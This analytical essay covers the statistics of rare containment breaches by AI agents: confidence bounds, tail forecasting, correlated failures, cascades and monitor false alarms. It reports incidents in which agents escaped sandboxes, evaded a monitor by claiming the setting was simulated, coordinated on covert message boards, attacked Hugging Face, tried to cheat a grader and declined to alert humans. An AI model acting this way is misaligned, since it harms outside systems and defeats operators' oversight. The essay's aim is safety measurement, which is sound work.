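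The largest count comes from Mills, whose sources said that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of incidents. They included sandbox escapes, attempts to get round monitors and other behaviour that an outside evaluator would consider problematic. The total includes successful and failed attempts, both in real use and in internal tests, some of which were designed to make the models misbehave. Most of the incidents had caused no known harm.

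Mills also reports that the companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. If there were 20,000 incidents, the rate would be one in 25 for 500,000 runs, or about one in 24,000 for 481 million, the size of Anthropic's wider search. A count this large doesn't conflict with Anthropic's finding of only four severe incidents, because Anthropic was looking for attacks on real systems and most of what Mills describes is milder.

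Other disclosures add single cases. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reports that OpenAI's models, also in a test run by Irregular, broke into a real website that had the same name as the fictional target. The similarity to the Opus 4.7 incident suggests that this kind of test fault was not a one-off at one company, but it doesn't show how many of Irregular's tests had the same fault without leading to a breach.

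In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' attacks. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The summary of a news article, Katz (2026), *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, instead describes the agents as escaping containment more than 80 times. These may not be the same events, because an agent might escape its operator's control without leaving its sandbox. The complaint's opening pages don't give the number of test runs, and they accuse OpenAI of refusing to provide details of all the incidents it knows about.

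It is also unclear whether the figure of 80 counts incidents, agents or runs. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face according to the complaint, and thousands according to other accounts. If the 80 includes this attack, it must be a count of incidents, because the attack alone involved far more than 80 agents. The number of runs that contained a breach would then be much larger.

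## How can a breach rate be estimated when breaches are too rare to appear in tests?

Anthropic had seven bad runs to count, but an operator hoping for a breach rate of one in a billion will probably see no breaches in testing and will have to work out what it can conclude from that.

If the true breach rate is p, the chance of seeing no breach in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. So if the true rate were above 3/n, n runs would contain no breach less than 5% of the time. When n runs contain no breach, statisticians therefore treat 3/n as an upper limit on the rate, with 95% confidence, and call this the rule of three.

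By this rule, Claude Opus 5's clean record in 129 browser scenarios is compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.3%. If Anthropic had found no incidents in its 141,006 hacking-test runs, the upper limit would have been 3 in 141,006, or one in 47,002. Live in the Future calculated the same rate from the three incidents Anthropic did find, so finding none would not have ruled that rate out.

Showing that a breach rate is below one in a billion takes about 3 billion runs without a breach, or about 4.7 billion if one breach occurs. The operator in the earlier example has a billion runs a year and wants at most a 1% yearly chance of any breach. It would need 300 billion runs without a breach, equal to 300 years of its customers' runs.

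### The same limit in aircraft and cars

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Seeing one failure would take 10 billion hours of testing on average, which is 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

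Butler and Finelli also examined a shortcut in which testers fix each bug as it appears, plot the falling failure rate, and extend the line. In one program, the failure rate per input dropped from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. The common bugs show up first, so each new bug takes longer to find than the last.

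Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar limit by a different route. They found that an observer with no prior opinion, after seeing a program run for t hours without failing, should give it an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. Someone who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must therefore observe a billion first or begin with strong reasons for confidence. In one of their examples, an engineer who will test for only a thousand hours but wants a median of a million hours to the next failure must already believe in that median before testing begins. For an agent, strong reasons for confidence would have to come from the design of its containment, since no feasible amount of observation can supply them.

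Driverless cars raise the same difficulty. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

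To estimate a driving death rate to within 20%, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths. At the death rate for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles and some 400 years. They would need the same number of failures whatever the rate, so estimating a breach rate of one in a billion runs to within 20% would take about 96 billion runs.

Agents are quicker to test than cars or aircraft because a company can run many thousands at once. Time is therefore less of an obstacle than money. Even at a dollar a run, 3 billion runs would cost $3 billion, and the company would have to spend that again for the next model.

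### What three incidents can prove

When a test contains a few breaches, the rate has a lower limit as well as an upper one. For Anthropic's three incidents in 141,006 runs, the upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer incidents would occur only 2.5% of the time, which gives an expected count of 8.77. The lower limit is the rate at which three or more would occur only 2.5% of the time, which gives an expected count of 0.62. Dividing these counts by 141,006 gives a 95% interval from about one in 228,000 to one in 16,000. At those rates, a billion similar runs would produce between 4,400 and 62,000 incidents.

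This calculation assumes that the incidents were independent and that Anthropic found all of them. It also applies only to future runs with the same mix of tasks and setups. It counts three incidents instead of six runs because four of the runs attacked the same company as a result of one unlucky name, so they weren't independent. Counting all six runs would give an interval that is too narrow, from one in 64,000 to one in 11,000. Even the three incidents aren't fully independent, because the same partner built all the exercises.

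An interval of this kind accounts only for chance, not for the choice of which runs to count. Anthropic's wider search of 481 million transcripts found four incidents, which gives an interval from one in 441 million to one in 47 million, far from the first interval.

### Breaches that a search misses

If a search finds only a share r of the breaches, the true count is the number found divided by r. Kalra and Paddock correct road injury figures this way. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, but one study suggested that a quarter of injuries went unreported, so the true figure would be 77/0.75, or about 103. With the same correction, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/(rn) on the breach rate when a search finds no breaches in n runs. To put that limit at one in a billion, an operator whose search catches half of all breaches needs 6 billion runs with no breach found,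 instead of 3 billion.

The value of r is hard to know. For its July review, Anthropic used an AI agent to pick out the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set that included the fourth incident. The wider search first selected 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. A breach was counted only if both stages caught it, so if each stage caught 90% of the breaches that reached it, r would be 81%.

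The wider search found all four known incidents again. This is limited evidence that it misses few breaches, because a search that catches only 47% of them would still find all four about 5% of the time. At that rate, the true count would be eight or nine. The known incidents may also have been easier to find than most, since Anthropic had already found them once.

The share can also vary with the kind of breach. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model had kept writing that everything was simulated, which led the monitor to classify the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50%. Counts may therefore miss breaches with a plausible excuse more often than others. An operator could estimate r by hiding known breaches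 among its transcripts and measuring what share the search finds, although planted breaches may be easier to spot than real ones.

### Forecasting from answers that look safe

Jones and colleagues tried to forecast failures that never appear in a test. A language model that refuses a dangerous request might still comply once if someone asked 10,000 times. Their method uses the probability that a given query produces a given behaviour, which they call the query's "elicitation probability". When the behaviour is a particular piece of text, researchers can calculate its probability from those the model assigns to each successive word, so they can measure risks much too small to show up in sampling.

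The next step is to rank the test queries by elicitation probability. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot the scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. If S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ, then among the riskiest queries

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

for some constants a and b. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, predicts a straight line like this under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score to expect from the riskiest of n queries.

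If the probabilities are written as powers of ten, the line means that each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the exponent of the highest probability shrinks in size by a constant factor. In this invented example, it shrinks by a third at each step. A developer who tested 1,000 queries could measure the first two rows and would forecast the rest.

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | In words |
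|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^(−6) | One in a million |
| 1,000 | 10^(−4) | One in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 10^(−2.67) | One in 460 |
| 100,000 | 10^(−1.78) | One in 60 |
| 1 million | 10^(−1.19) | One in 15 |

The model would almost certainly never show the behaviour in the test. Among a million queries, the developer should expect at least one with about a 7% chance of producing it.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of behaviour. The first was giving out information about making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The second was choosing the worse option in multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. For these questions, the researchers varied the model's standing instructions about 100,000 times. They made forecasts using between 100 and 1,000 queries and checked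 them against sets up to 1,000 times larger.

The table compares the average errors with those of a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the top ten. An error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest query, dangerous substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold, dangerous substances | 0.8 | 3.7 |
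| Chance of at least one harmful output, dangerous substances | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Riskiest instructions, multiple choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of instructions above a risk threshold, multiple choice | 1.0 | 4.1 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, which is large, though some forecasts did better. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict how risky the worst of 90,000 would be, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous substances were within a factor of ten. They underestimated the risk about a third of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates matter because they give false reassurance. The method is accurate enough to distinguish a rate of one in a million from one in a billion, but not from one in 10 million.

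Going from a thousand queries to a billion means extrapolating across six orders of magnitude, twice as many as anyone has checked. Jones and colleagues expect the line to still fit at that scale, but testing this would be expensive.

The method is also harder to apply to agents. A breach can happen in many ways over hundreds of actions, so researchers have no single piece of text whose probability they could calculate. They can instead repeat each task many times and count the breaches. Jones and colleagues tried this with ordinary queries, sampling 100 to 500 answers to each, and the forecasts were still accurate, with an average error of 0.17 for the riskiest query. But repeating 1,000 agent tasks 100 times each takes 100,000 runs, and still reveals little about tasks with a breach rate far below one in a hundred.

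### Making rare failures more frequent

Another approach, called importance sampling, is to change the model so that it fails more often and then correct for the change. Suppose an altered model gives 100 harmful answers out of 1,000, and the original model was ten million times less likely to produce each of them. Each harmful answer then counts as one ten-millionth of an answer, so the estimated harmful-answer rate for the original model is 100 × 10^(−7) / 1,000, or one in 100 million. This estimate requires only 1,000 samples.

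Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, shifted models' internal activity in a direction associated with unsafe answers. This let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and they generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with plain repetition. They also showed that sampling one answer per request can miss many requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, and gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when they sampled 10,000 answers to each.

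In September 2026, Yang, Mittal and colleagues estimated much lower probabilities, down to one in a billion, by altering the model's weights instead (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*). For one family of events rarer than one in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain repetition, even counting the training of the altered model. On the smaller of their two models, 95% of estimates for events this rare were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

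The risk to agents motivated this work, but neither model tested was an agent. They had about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, both small by current standards, and each estimate was for one fixed prompt. Long runs are a particular problem for importance sampling because its correction multiplies together one ratio for every word the model writes, so small discrepancies build up. The estimate can also come out much too low, with no sign of error, if the altered model rarely fails in one of the ways the original could.

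A cruder method for agents is to create openings on purpose and measure how often agents use them. Suppose they use one opening in a hundred. To keep the breach rate to one in a billion, openings must then occur in at most one run in 10 million. Showing this takes about 30 million clean checks of the setup instead of 3 billion clean runs, and checking a setup with an ordinary program costs much less than having an agent finish a task. The estimate is accurate only if agents use planted openings about as often as real ones. The operator must also be able to recognize an opening, and Anthropic and its partner missed one when they didn't notice that their test machines were online.

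### What breaks a forecast

All these methods assume that the tests resemble real use. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models.

Schwarzer and Niekum explain one way a forecast can come out too low, using a simple simulated agent that crosses a grid to reach a goal. About 0.15% of the grids contain many traps. A test of 96 grids usually includes none of these, but a deployment of 1,920 grids includes about three. The test scores then contain no information about traps, so extending a line through them gives too low a forecast, and a better statistical method wouldn't help. They instead trained the agent so that its worst cases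 fell closer to the line, which cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14. But the training included grids with traps, so it offers little protection against a danger nobody has thought of.

Anthropic's incidents involved a kind of hacking exercise that the company had never tested its models on, one that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Earlier reports on its models had described milder forms of the same behaviour, so the audits had detected the tendency but not how severe it could become. Anthropic has since added this kind of exercise to its tests and expects that other gaps remain.

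Anthropic later found a warning sign in Mythos 5's training records. In about one in 4,000 episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and excused it on the grounds that the setting was simulated. Behaviour that common can be measured without billions of runs, but the company had not been tracking this kind of biased reasoning closely. Counting milder misbehaviour is probably the most practical way to get early warning of severe breaches, although nobody knows the ratio between the two well enough to calculate one rate from the other.

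Jones and colleagues draw their test and deployment queries from the same source, an assumption that attackers deliberately break by changing a request until it works and then reusing it. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an attacker who searches for the right wording could raise it greatly.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. The usual concern, which Anthropic also raises, is that they behave better, so tests understate the risk. But in Anthropic's replication of the Mythos 5 incident, the models did serious harm only when they had concluded that the situation was fake. Tests could therefore overstate the risk from a model that is reckless only in simulations, although Mythos 5 was reckless in reality too. Because the error can go in either direction, an operator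 can't correct for it by adding a safety margin of known size.

Even a good estimate may no longer apply when the model changes. An operator with a billion runs a year and a new model every three months gets about 250 million runs from each model. If a model had no breaches in those runs, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its breach rate at one in 83 million, just as it was being replaced. Littlewood and Strigini considered how far a good history can replace new evidence. Someone who starts with no prior opinion and sees n successes in n attempts should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a developer's last eight models had all met their safety target, this formula would give the ninth a 90% chance of meeting it, which is far short of the confidence that a one-in-a-billion target requires.

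Small changes to a model can also matter. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for stopping when it meets a legitimate obstacle and one without. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on the company's alignment tests, but the gap was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it for release. Anthropic now thinks leaving out the exercises was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

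## What changes when agents fail together?

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N assumes that each run fails independently of the others. In practice, a million runs of one product usually share a model, standing instructions and isolation software. They may also share a vendor, as Anthropic's incidents did, or a channel through which agents can communicate. A flaw in any of these affects every run at once. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, points out that preventing agents from communicating doesn't make them independent, because a common environment or equally difficult tasks can still link their results.

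Dependence between runs doesn't change the expected number of breaches, but it can greatly change the chance of at least one. By Bouke's bounds, for N runs that each have a breach probability of p, that chance ranges from p, when either all runs breach or none do, to Np (capped at 100%), when breaches coincide as rarely as possible. For a million runs at a breach rate of one in a million, the chance could therefore be anywhere from one in a million to 100%.

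### One flaw shared by a million runs

Suppose an operator carries out a million runs. In one case, the runs are independent and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a breach. In the other, all the runs use the same sandbox, which has a 1% chance of containing a flaw. If the flaw is present, each run has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a breach, and otherwise no breach can happen. The average breach rate is one in a million in both cases.

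| | Independent runs | Possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected breaches | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one breach | 63% | 1% |
| Average number of breaches in the worst 1% of cases | About 4 | About 100 |
| Chance of at least one breach if the runs double | 86% | 1% |

When agents might share a flaw, the operator will probably see no failures, but if any occur, there will be about a hundred.

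Testing also takes fewer runs when agents fail together. If the flaw is there, a test of 30,000 runs will reveal it about 95% of the time, so a clean test lowers the chance of a flaw from 1% to about 0.05%. With independent runs, the operator would need 3 million clean runs to show that the breach rate is below one in a million. But the 30,000-run test covers only the setup the operator used. After a new model or a change to the sandbox, the chance of a flaw may be back at 1%.

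Over 300 setups with independent flaws, the chance that at least one causes a breach is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. About three of the setups should be flawed, and each of those would produce about 100 breaches in a million runs. A company that changed part of its system every day would go through 300 setups in under a year. Breaches are then almost certain again, this time because of the number of setups. The number of distinct flaws often matters more than the number of runs. A hundred times as many runs on one setup would have left the chance at 1%.

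The rule of three applies to setups as well. To show that a new setup has less than a 1% chance of a flaw, an operator needs about 300 past setups without a flaw, however many runs each handled. Successive updates to a sandbox reuse most of the old code, so 300 updates may amount to far fewer than 300 independent tests.

An operator could instead divide its million runs among 300 different setups, each with its own 1% chance of a flaw. The expected number of breaches would still be 1, but the chance of at least one would rise from 1% to about 57%. A flawed setup would usually produce one breach or none, whereas a flaw in a single shared setup would produce 100. Dividing the runs therefore makes sense for an operator that can recover from one breach but not from a hundred, but not if a single breach could be catastrophic.

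### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from separate sandboxes that had no direct internet access. The sandboxes shared an internal server that supplied software packages.

The first signs came during training in May 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 12 May, an agent that couldn't reach a file it needed left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found such notes the next day and began adding their own. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet through the server, and an internal team noticed both the notes and the forbidden access around that time.

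OpenAI missed another chance a month later. On 26 June, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gained administrator control of the server. A security alert led responders to the test the next day. They saw that its agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the server. Responders then discovered the administrator access, rebuilt the server and stopped giving new runs the login that many agents had shared. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand why the messages mattered, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

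OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, where each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret.

| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 10 | An agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and posts them on the board |
| 11 | Agents get into Hugging Face's production systems, and hundreds drop other work to join in |
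| 12 | Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stop at the same moment for unknown reasons |
| 13 | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 16 | Hugging Face publicly reports an intrusion |
| 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to agents attacking its own systems, and it begins stopping the test |
| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |
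| 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data. The agents behind the 19 July alert ran on a different internal model and had regained control of the package server using material that earlier agents had left there, so the failure had passed between models as well as between runs.

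METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with the safety group Redwood Research, counts roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack. Early coverage reported thousands of agents, which seems to have been too high. OpenAI had meant to keep all of these agents apart, so about 1,200 runs contained a breach, including the about 500 that took no part in the attack.

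So many runs failed in the same way largely because they shared the same conditions. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, many of which were probably impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. From these figures, Bouke calculates that a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

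The agents also shared a mistaken belief, drawn from the published paper on ExploitGym, that a grader would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the secret. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says they had a universal way to cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to get it past this grader. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have scored full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

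The agents also shared a training history. About 95% of those in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The internal model had trained during the weeks when the old message board existed. OpenAI later found that serious forms of unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply during one of the model's training runs. Rebuilding the server erased the old messages but not what the model had learned, and its agents had a new board within two days of the restart.

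METR concluded that the agents together achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have. Some agents near the end of their budgets agreed to experiments that could ruin their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

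The investigators had only six days on site and left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. Axios reports that Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". The count of agents on the board comes mainly from a simple text search, so it is more reliable than the findings about motives.

OpenAI concluded that every security goal needs several independent controls, because a group of agents may find any single gap. It describes the incident as a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. That combination probably wasn't rare, since its agents had been improvising message boards since May and more than a fifth of the test had never been solved. OpenAI now also expects responders to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. If that rule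 had been in force on 27 June, the test would probably have stopped then.

In preliminary experiments after the incident, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. This is good evidence that the breach rate would be much lower in ordinary use. But the remaining breaches may not be independent, because every customer's agent would rely on the same instructions and software.

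For estimating a breach rate, the 700 runs in the attack are closer to one observation than to 700, just as Anthropic's four runs against the same company counted as one incident.

### When one breach leads to another

A shared flaw makes agents fail side by side. Agents can also set one another off, as they did when hundreds joined the attack on Hugging Face. The branching number, R, is the average number of further breaches that each breach causes directly. If R is below 1, a cascade dies out, and one initial breach leads on average to this many breaches in total:

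1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

At R = 0.5 the total is 2, and at R = 0.9 it is 10. When R is above 1, the cascade can keep growing until it runs short of agents to reach. At R = 1.5, the tenth round of spread would average about 58 breaches. Some cascades still die out early by chance. At R = 1.5, about 42% do so if the number of new breaches caused by each breach follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events.

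Tests that run one agent at a time measure only the breaches that start on their own. If each breach directly causes an average of 0.9 more when agents work alongside one another (R = 0.9), the expected total is ten times the estimate from those tests.

R, the average number of agents that each compromised agent goes on to compromise, depends on how many agents it can reach and how likely each is to follow it. If its message reaches 100 agents and each has a 0.5% chance of acting on it, R is 0.5 and the cascade dies out. If 1,000 agents read the same channel, R is 5. Adding agents to a shared channel therefore increases both the number of initial breaches and the damage that follows from each. Dividing the 1,000 agents into ten equal groups that can't communicate with each other brings R back to 0.5.

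On OpenAI's package server, 53 agents had posted within three hours of the first message on the main board, and 76 within six. After the attack on Hugging Face began, participation among the 533 agents then active on the board rose from about 20% to more than 90%. R must have been well above 1 in the early hours, but these figures don't give a precise value, because a single post could recruit every agent that looked at the board and new batches of agents joined on 10 and 11 July. Dividing the number of recruits by the number of participants doesn't help either, because the result is just under 1 for any cascade that has ended.

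Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work in the US Federal Reserve system, analyse similar thresholds mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They treat a fleet of agents built on one model much as a regulator would treat banks exposed to the same shock. In their analysis, separating the agents into segments helps against contagion, and so does making them different enough that an exploit for one doesn't work on the next, but neither measure removes the risk from a flaw in the model itself. The average harm in the worst cases, divided by the number of agents, never falls below a fixed minimum, however large the fleet becomes.

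In the sandbox example too, adding more runs evens out independent risks but not shared ones. With a million independent runs, the worst 1% of cases would average about 4 breaches. With a billion, they would average about 1,080, or 1.1 per million runs. If the runs might share a flaw, the worst 1% of cases would average 100,000 breaches in a billion runs, or 100 per million, the same rate as with a million runs.

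Nagaraj and Lee also consider agents that defer to their peers. If agents become more deferential under stress, they can fail together even without an outside shock. The agent that carried on because its peers were "doing it" fits this description. But deference can also restrain agents. METR describes an agent that asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. It dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as social engineering.

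Nagaraj and Lee use illustrative parameter values and leave fitting them to real fleets as an open problem. They show mathematically that thresholds exist under their assumptions, but not which side of a threshold any real fleet is on. They also argue that detection cannot substitute for prevention when harm is irreversible. This argument depends on review being unable to intercept the irreversible action, which is doubtful wherever an operator can hold an action until somebody approves it.

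### Teams that check less

Many companies put agents in teams partly hoping they will catch one another's mistakes. If nine agents each had an independent 50% chance of noticing a problem, all nine would miss it only once in 512 times. But Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that a team of nine can do worse than one agent working alone.

In one of their tasks, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour. In the other task, they built a news recommender that was supposed to attract views and avoid misinformation, which also conflicted. Each team had eight coders and a manager that divided up the work.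 The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught in the first task and the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation in the second. The table shows how many percentage points lower the teams scored than a single agent running on the same model.

| Claude model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
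| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on different work.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, each member's tendency to leave a problem to the others. On the sepsis task, teams were less likely to try the finished program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to fix it when they did. In a statistical analysis, these differences account for 84% of the sepsis gap but only 16% of the gap on the recommender. Even the 84% doesn't prove that the differences caused the gap, because the researchers assigned team structures at random but only observed how much each team tested and fixed.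 The Hugging Face transcripts contain a similar pattern. METR quotes an agent that found exposed credentials, considered reporting them and decided that this wasn't its task.

The best remedy for the gap between teams and single agents was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. With both measures, teams on the sepsis task scored about as well as a single agent, or better. On the recommender task, they came within a few points, except for Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind. Giving the team a group chat didn't reliably close the gap, nor did having agents review each other's work, even when told to look for safety problems.

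Missing a case of sepsis is different from breaching containment, and Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so their results don't show how much teamwork changes breach rates. An operator could measure the effect by planting the same opening in the sandboxes of single agents and of teams, then comparing how often each uses it and how often each reports it.

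## Why do rare breaches produce mostly false alarms?

If agents in a team tend to leave problems to one another, an operator can add a separate monitor, a program that reads the record of each run and raises an alarm when it finds signs of a breach. But harmless runs vastly outnumber breaches, so nearly all of the alarms can be false even if the monitor does very well in tests.

Suppose an operator has a billion runs a year and a breach rate of one in a million, so 1,000 runs contain a breach. Its monitor has a sensitivity of 99%, meaning it flags 99% of real breaches, and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, meaning it flags one harmless run in a thousand.

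| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a breach | 990 | 10 |
| Harmless runs | About 1 million | About 999 million |

Only about one alarm in a thousand is real. At five minutes each, checking them all would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 40 people. A large AI company could afford that. Keeping the reviewers alert would be harder, since each would find only about one real breach every two weeks of full-time work, after dismissing about a thousand false alarms.

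### Precision and the base rate

The share of alarms that are real is called the monitor's precision. Write p for the breach rate, s for the sensitivity and q for the false-positive rate. Among N runs, the monitor raises Nps true alarms and N(1 − p)q false ones. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms gives Bayes' rule for this case:

precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)q)

The number of runs, N, cancels out, so precision doesn't depend on it. An operator with a billion runs gets the same proportion of false alarms as one with a thousand, but has a million times as many alarms to read.

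Half the alarms are real when ps equals (1 − p)q. When breaches are rare and the monitor is sensitive, this requires a false-positive rate about as low as the breach rate. In the table, sensitivity stays at 99% and only the false-positive rate changes.

| False-positive rate | Total alarms | Precision | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 1,001,000 | 0.1% | 83,000 |
| One in 10,000 | 101,000 | 1% | 8,400 |
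| One in 100,000 | 11,000 | 9% | 920 |
| One in a million | 2,000 | 50% | 170 |
| One in 10 million | 1,100 | 91% | 90 |

Sensitivity has much less effect on precision. If sensitivity fell from 99% to 70%, the monitor would miss 300 breaches instead of 10, but precision would fall only from 0.10% to 0.07%.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to programs that look for hackers in computer logs. The base rate is how common something is before anyone tests for it, and the fallacy is to ignore that rate. In a fuller version from 2000, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, he gives the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

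Axelsson's main example is a small office network with 100,000 logged events a day, two of which are intrusions. A detector that catches every intrusion and has a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 raises about one false alarm a day, so two-thirds of its alarms are real. At a rate of one in a thousand, it raises 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms are real. In the published test results Axelsson examined, several detectors had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than one in 100,000, though the best came close to it. The detectors in the largest of these tests also caught far fewer attacks of new kinds than of known kinds.

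Axelsson's base rate was one in 50,000, which is 20 times the breach rate in the example of a billion runs. A monitor for that operator's agents therefore needs about one-twentieth the false-positive rate of an office intrusion detector to reach the same precision.

He knew of no experiments on how false alarms affect computer security staff, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most would stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false. Something similar may have happened at Anthropic. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), human reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags on faulty training exercises as false positives, and the exercises stayed in use for longer than they should have. By that spring the company was producing new exercises faster than it could check them. When it stopped to check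 them all, it flagged more than 10%. If reviewers dismiss true alarms when one item in ten has a problem, they will probably dismiss more of them when only one in a million does.

### Screening in stages

Operators can reduce the number of false alarms by giving flagged runs a second check before any person sees them. The effect is easy to follow using odds, which are the probability that a run contains a breach divided by the probability that it doesn't. An alarm multiplies these odds by s/q. For the monitor above, s/q is 0.99/0.001, or 990, so an alarm raises the odds from about 1 in a million to about 1 in 1,010.

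Suppose a second monitor with the same error rates reads only the flagged runs. If its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's, a second alarm multiplies the odds of a real breach by 990 again, to about even. That leaves 980 real breaches and about 1,000 false alarms, which people can review in 165 hours instead of 83,000. However, the second monitor misses 10 more breaches, bringing the total missed to 20.

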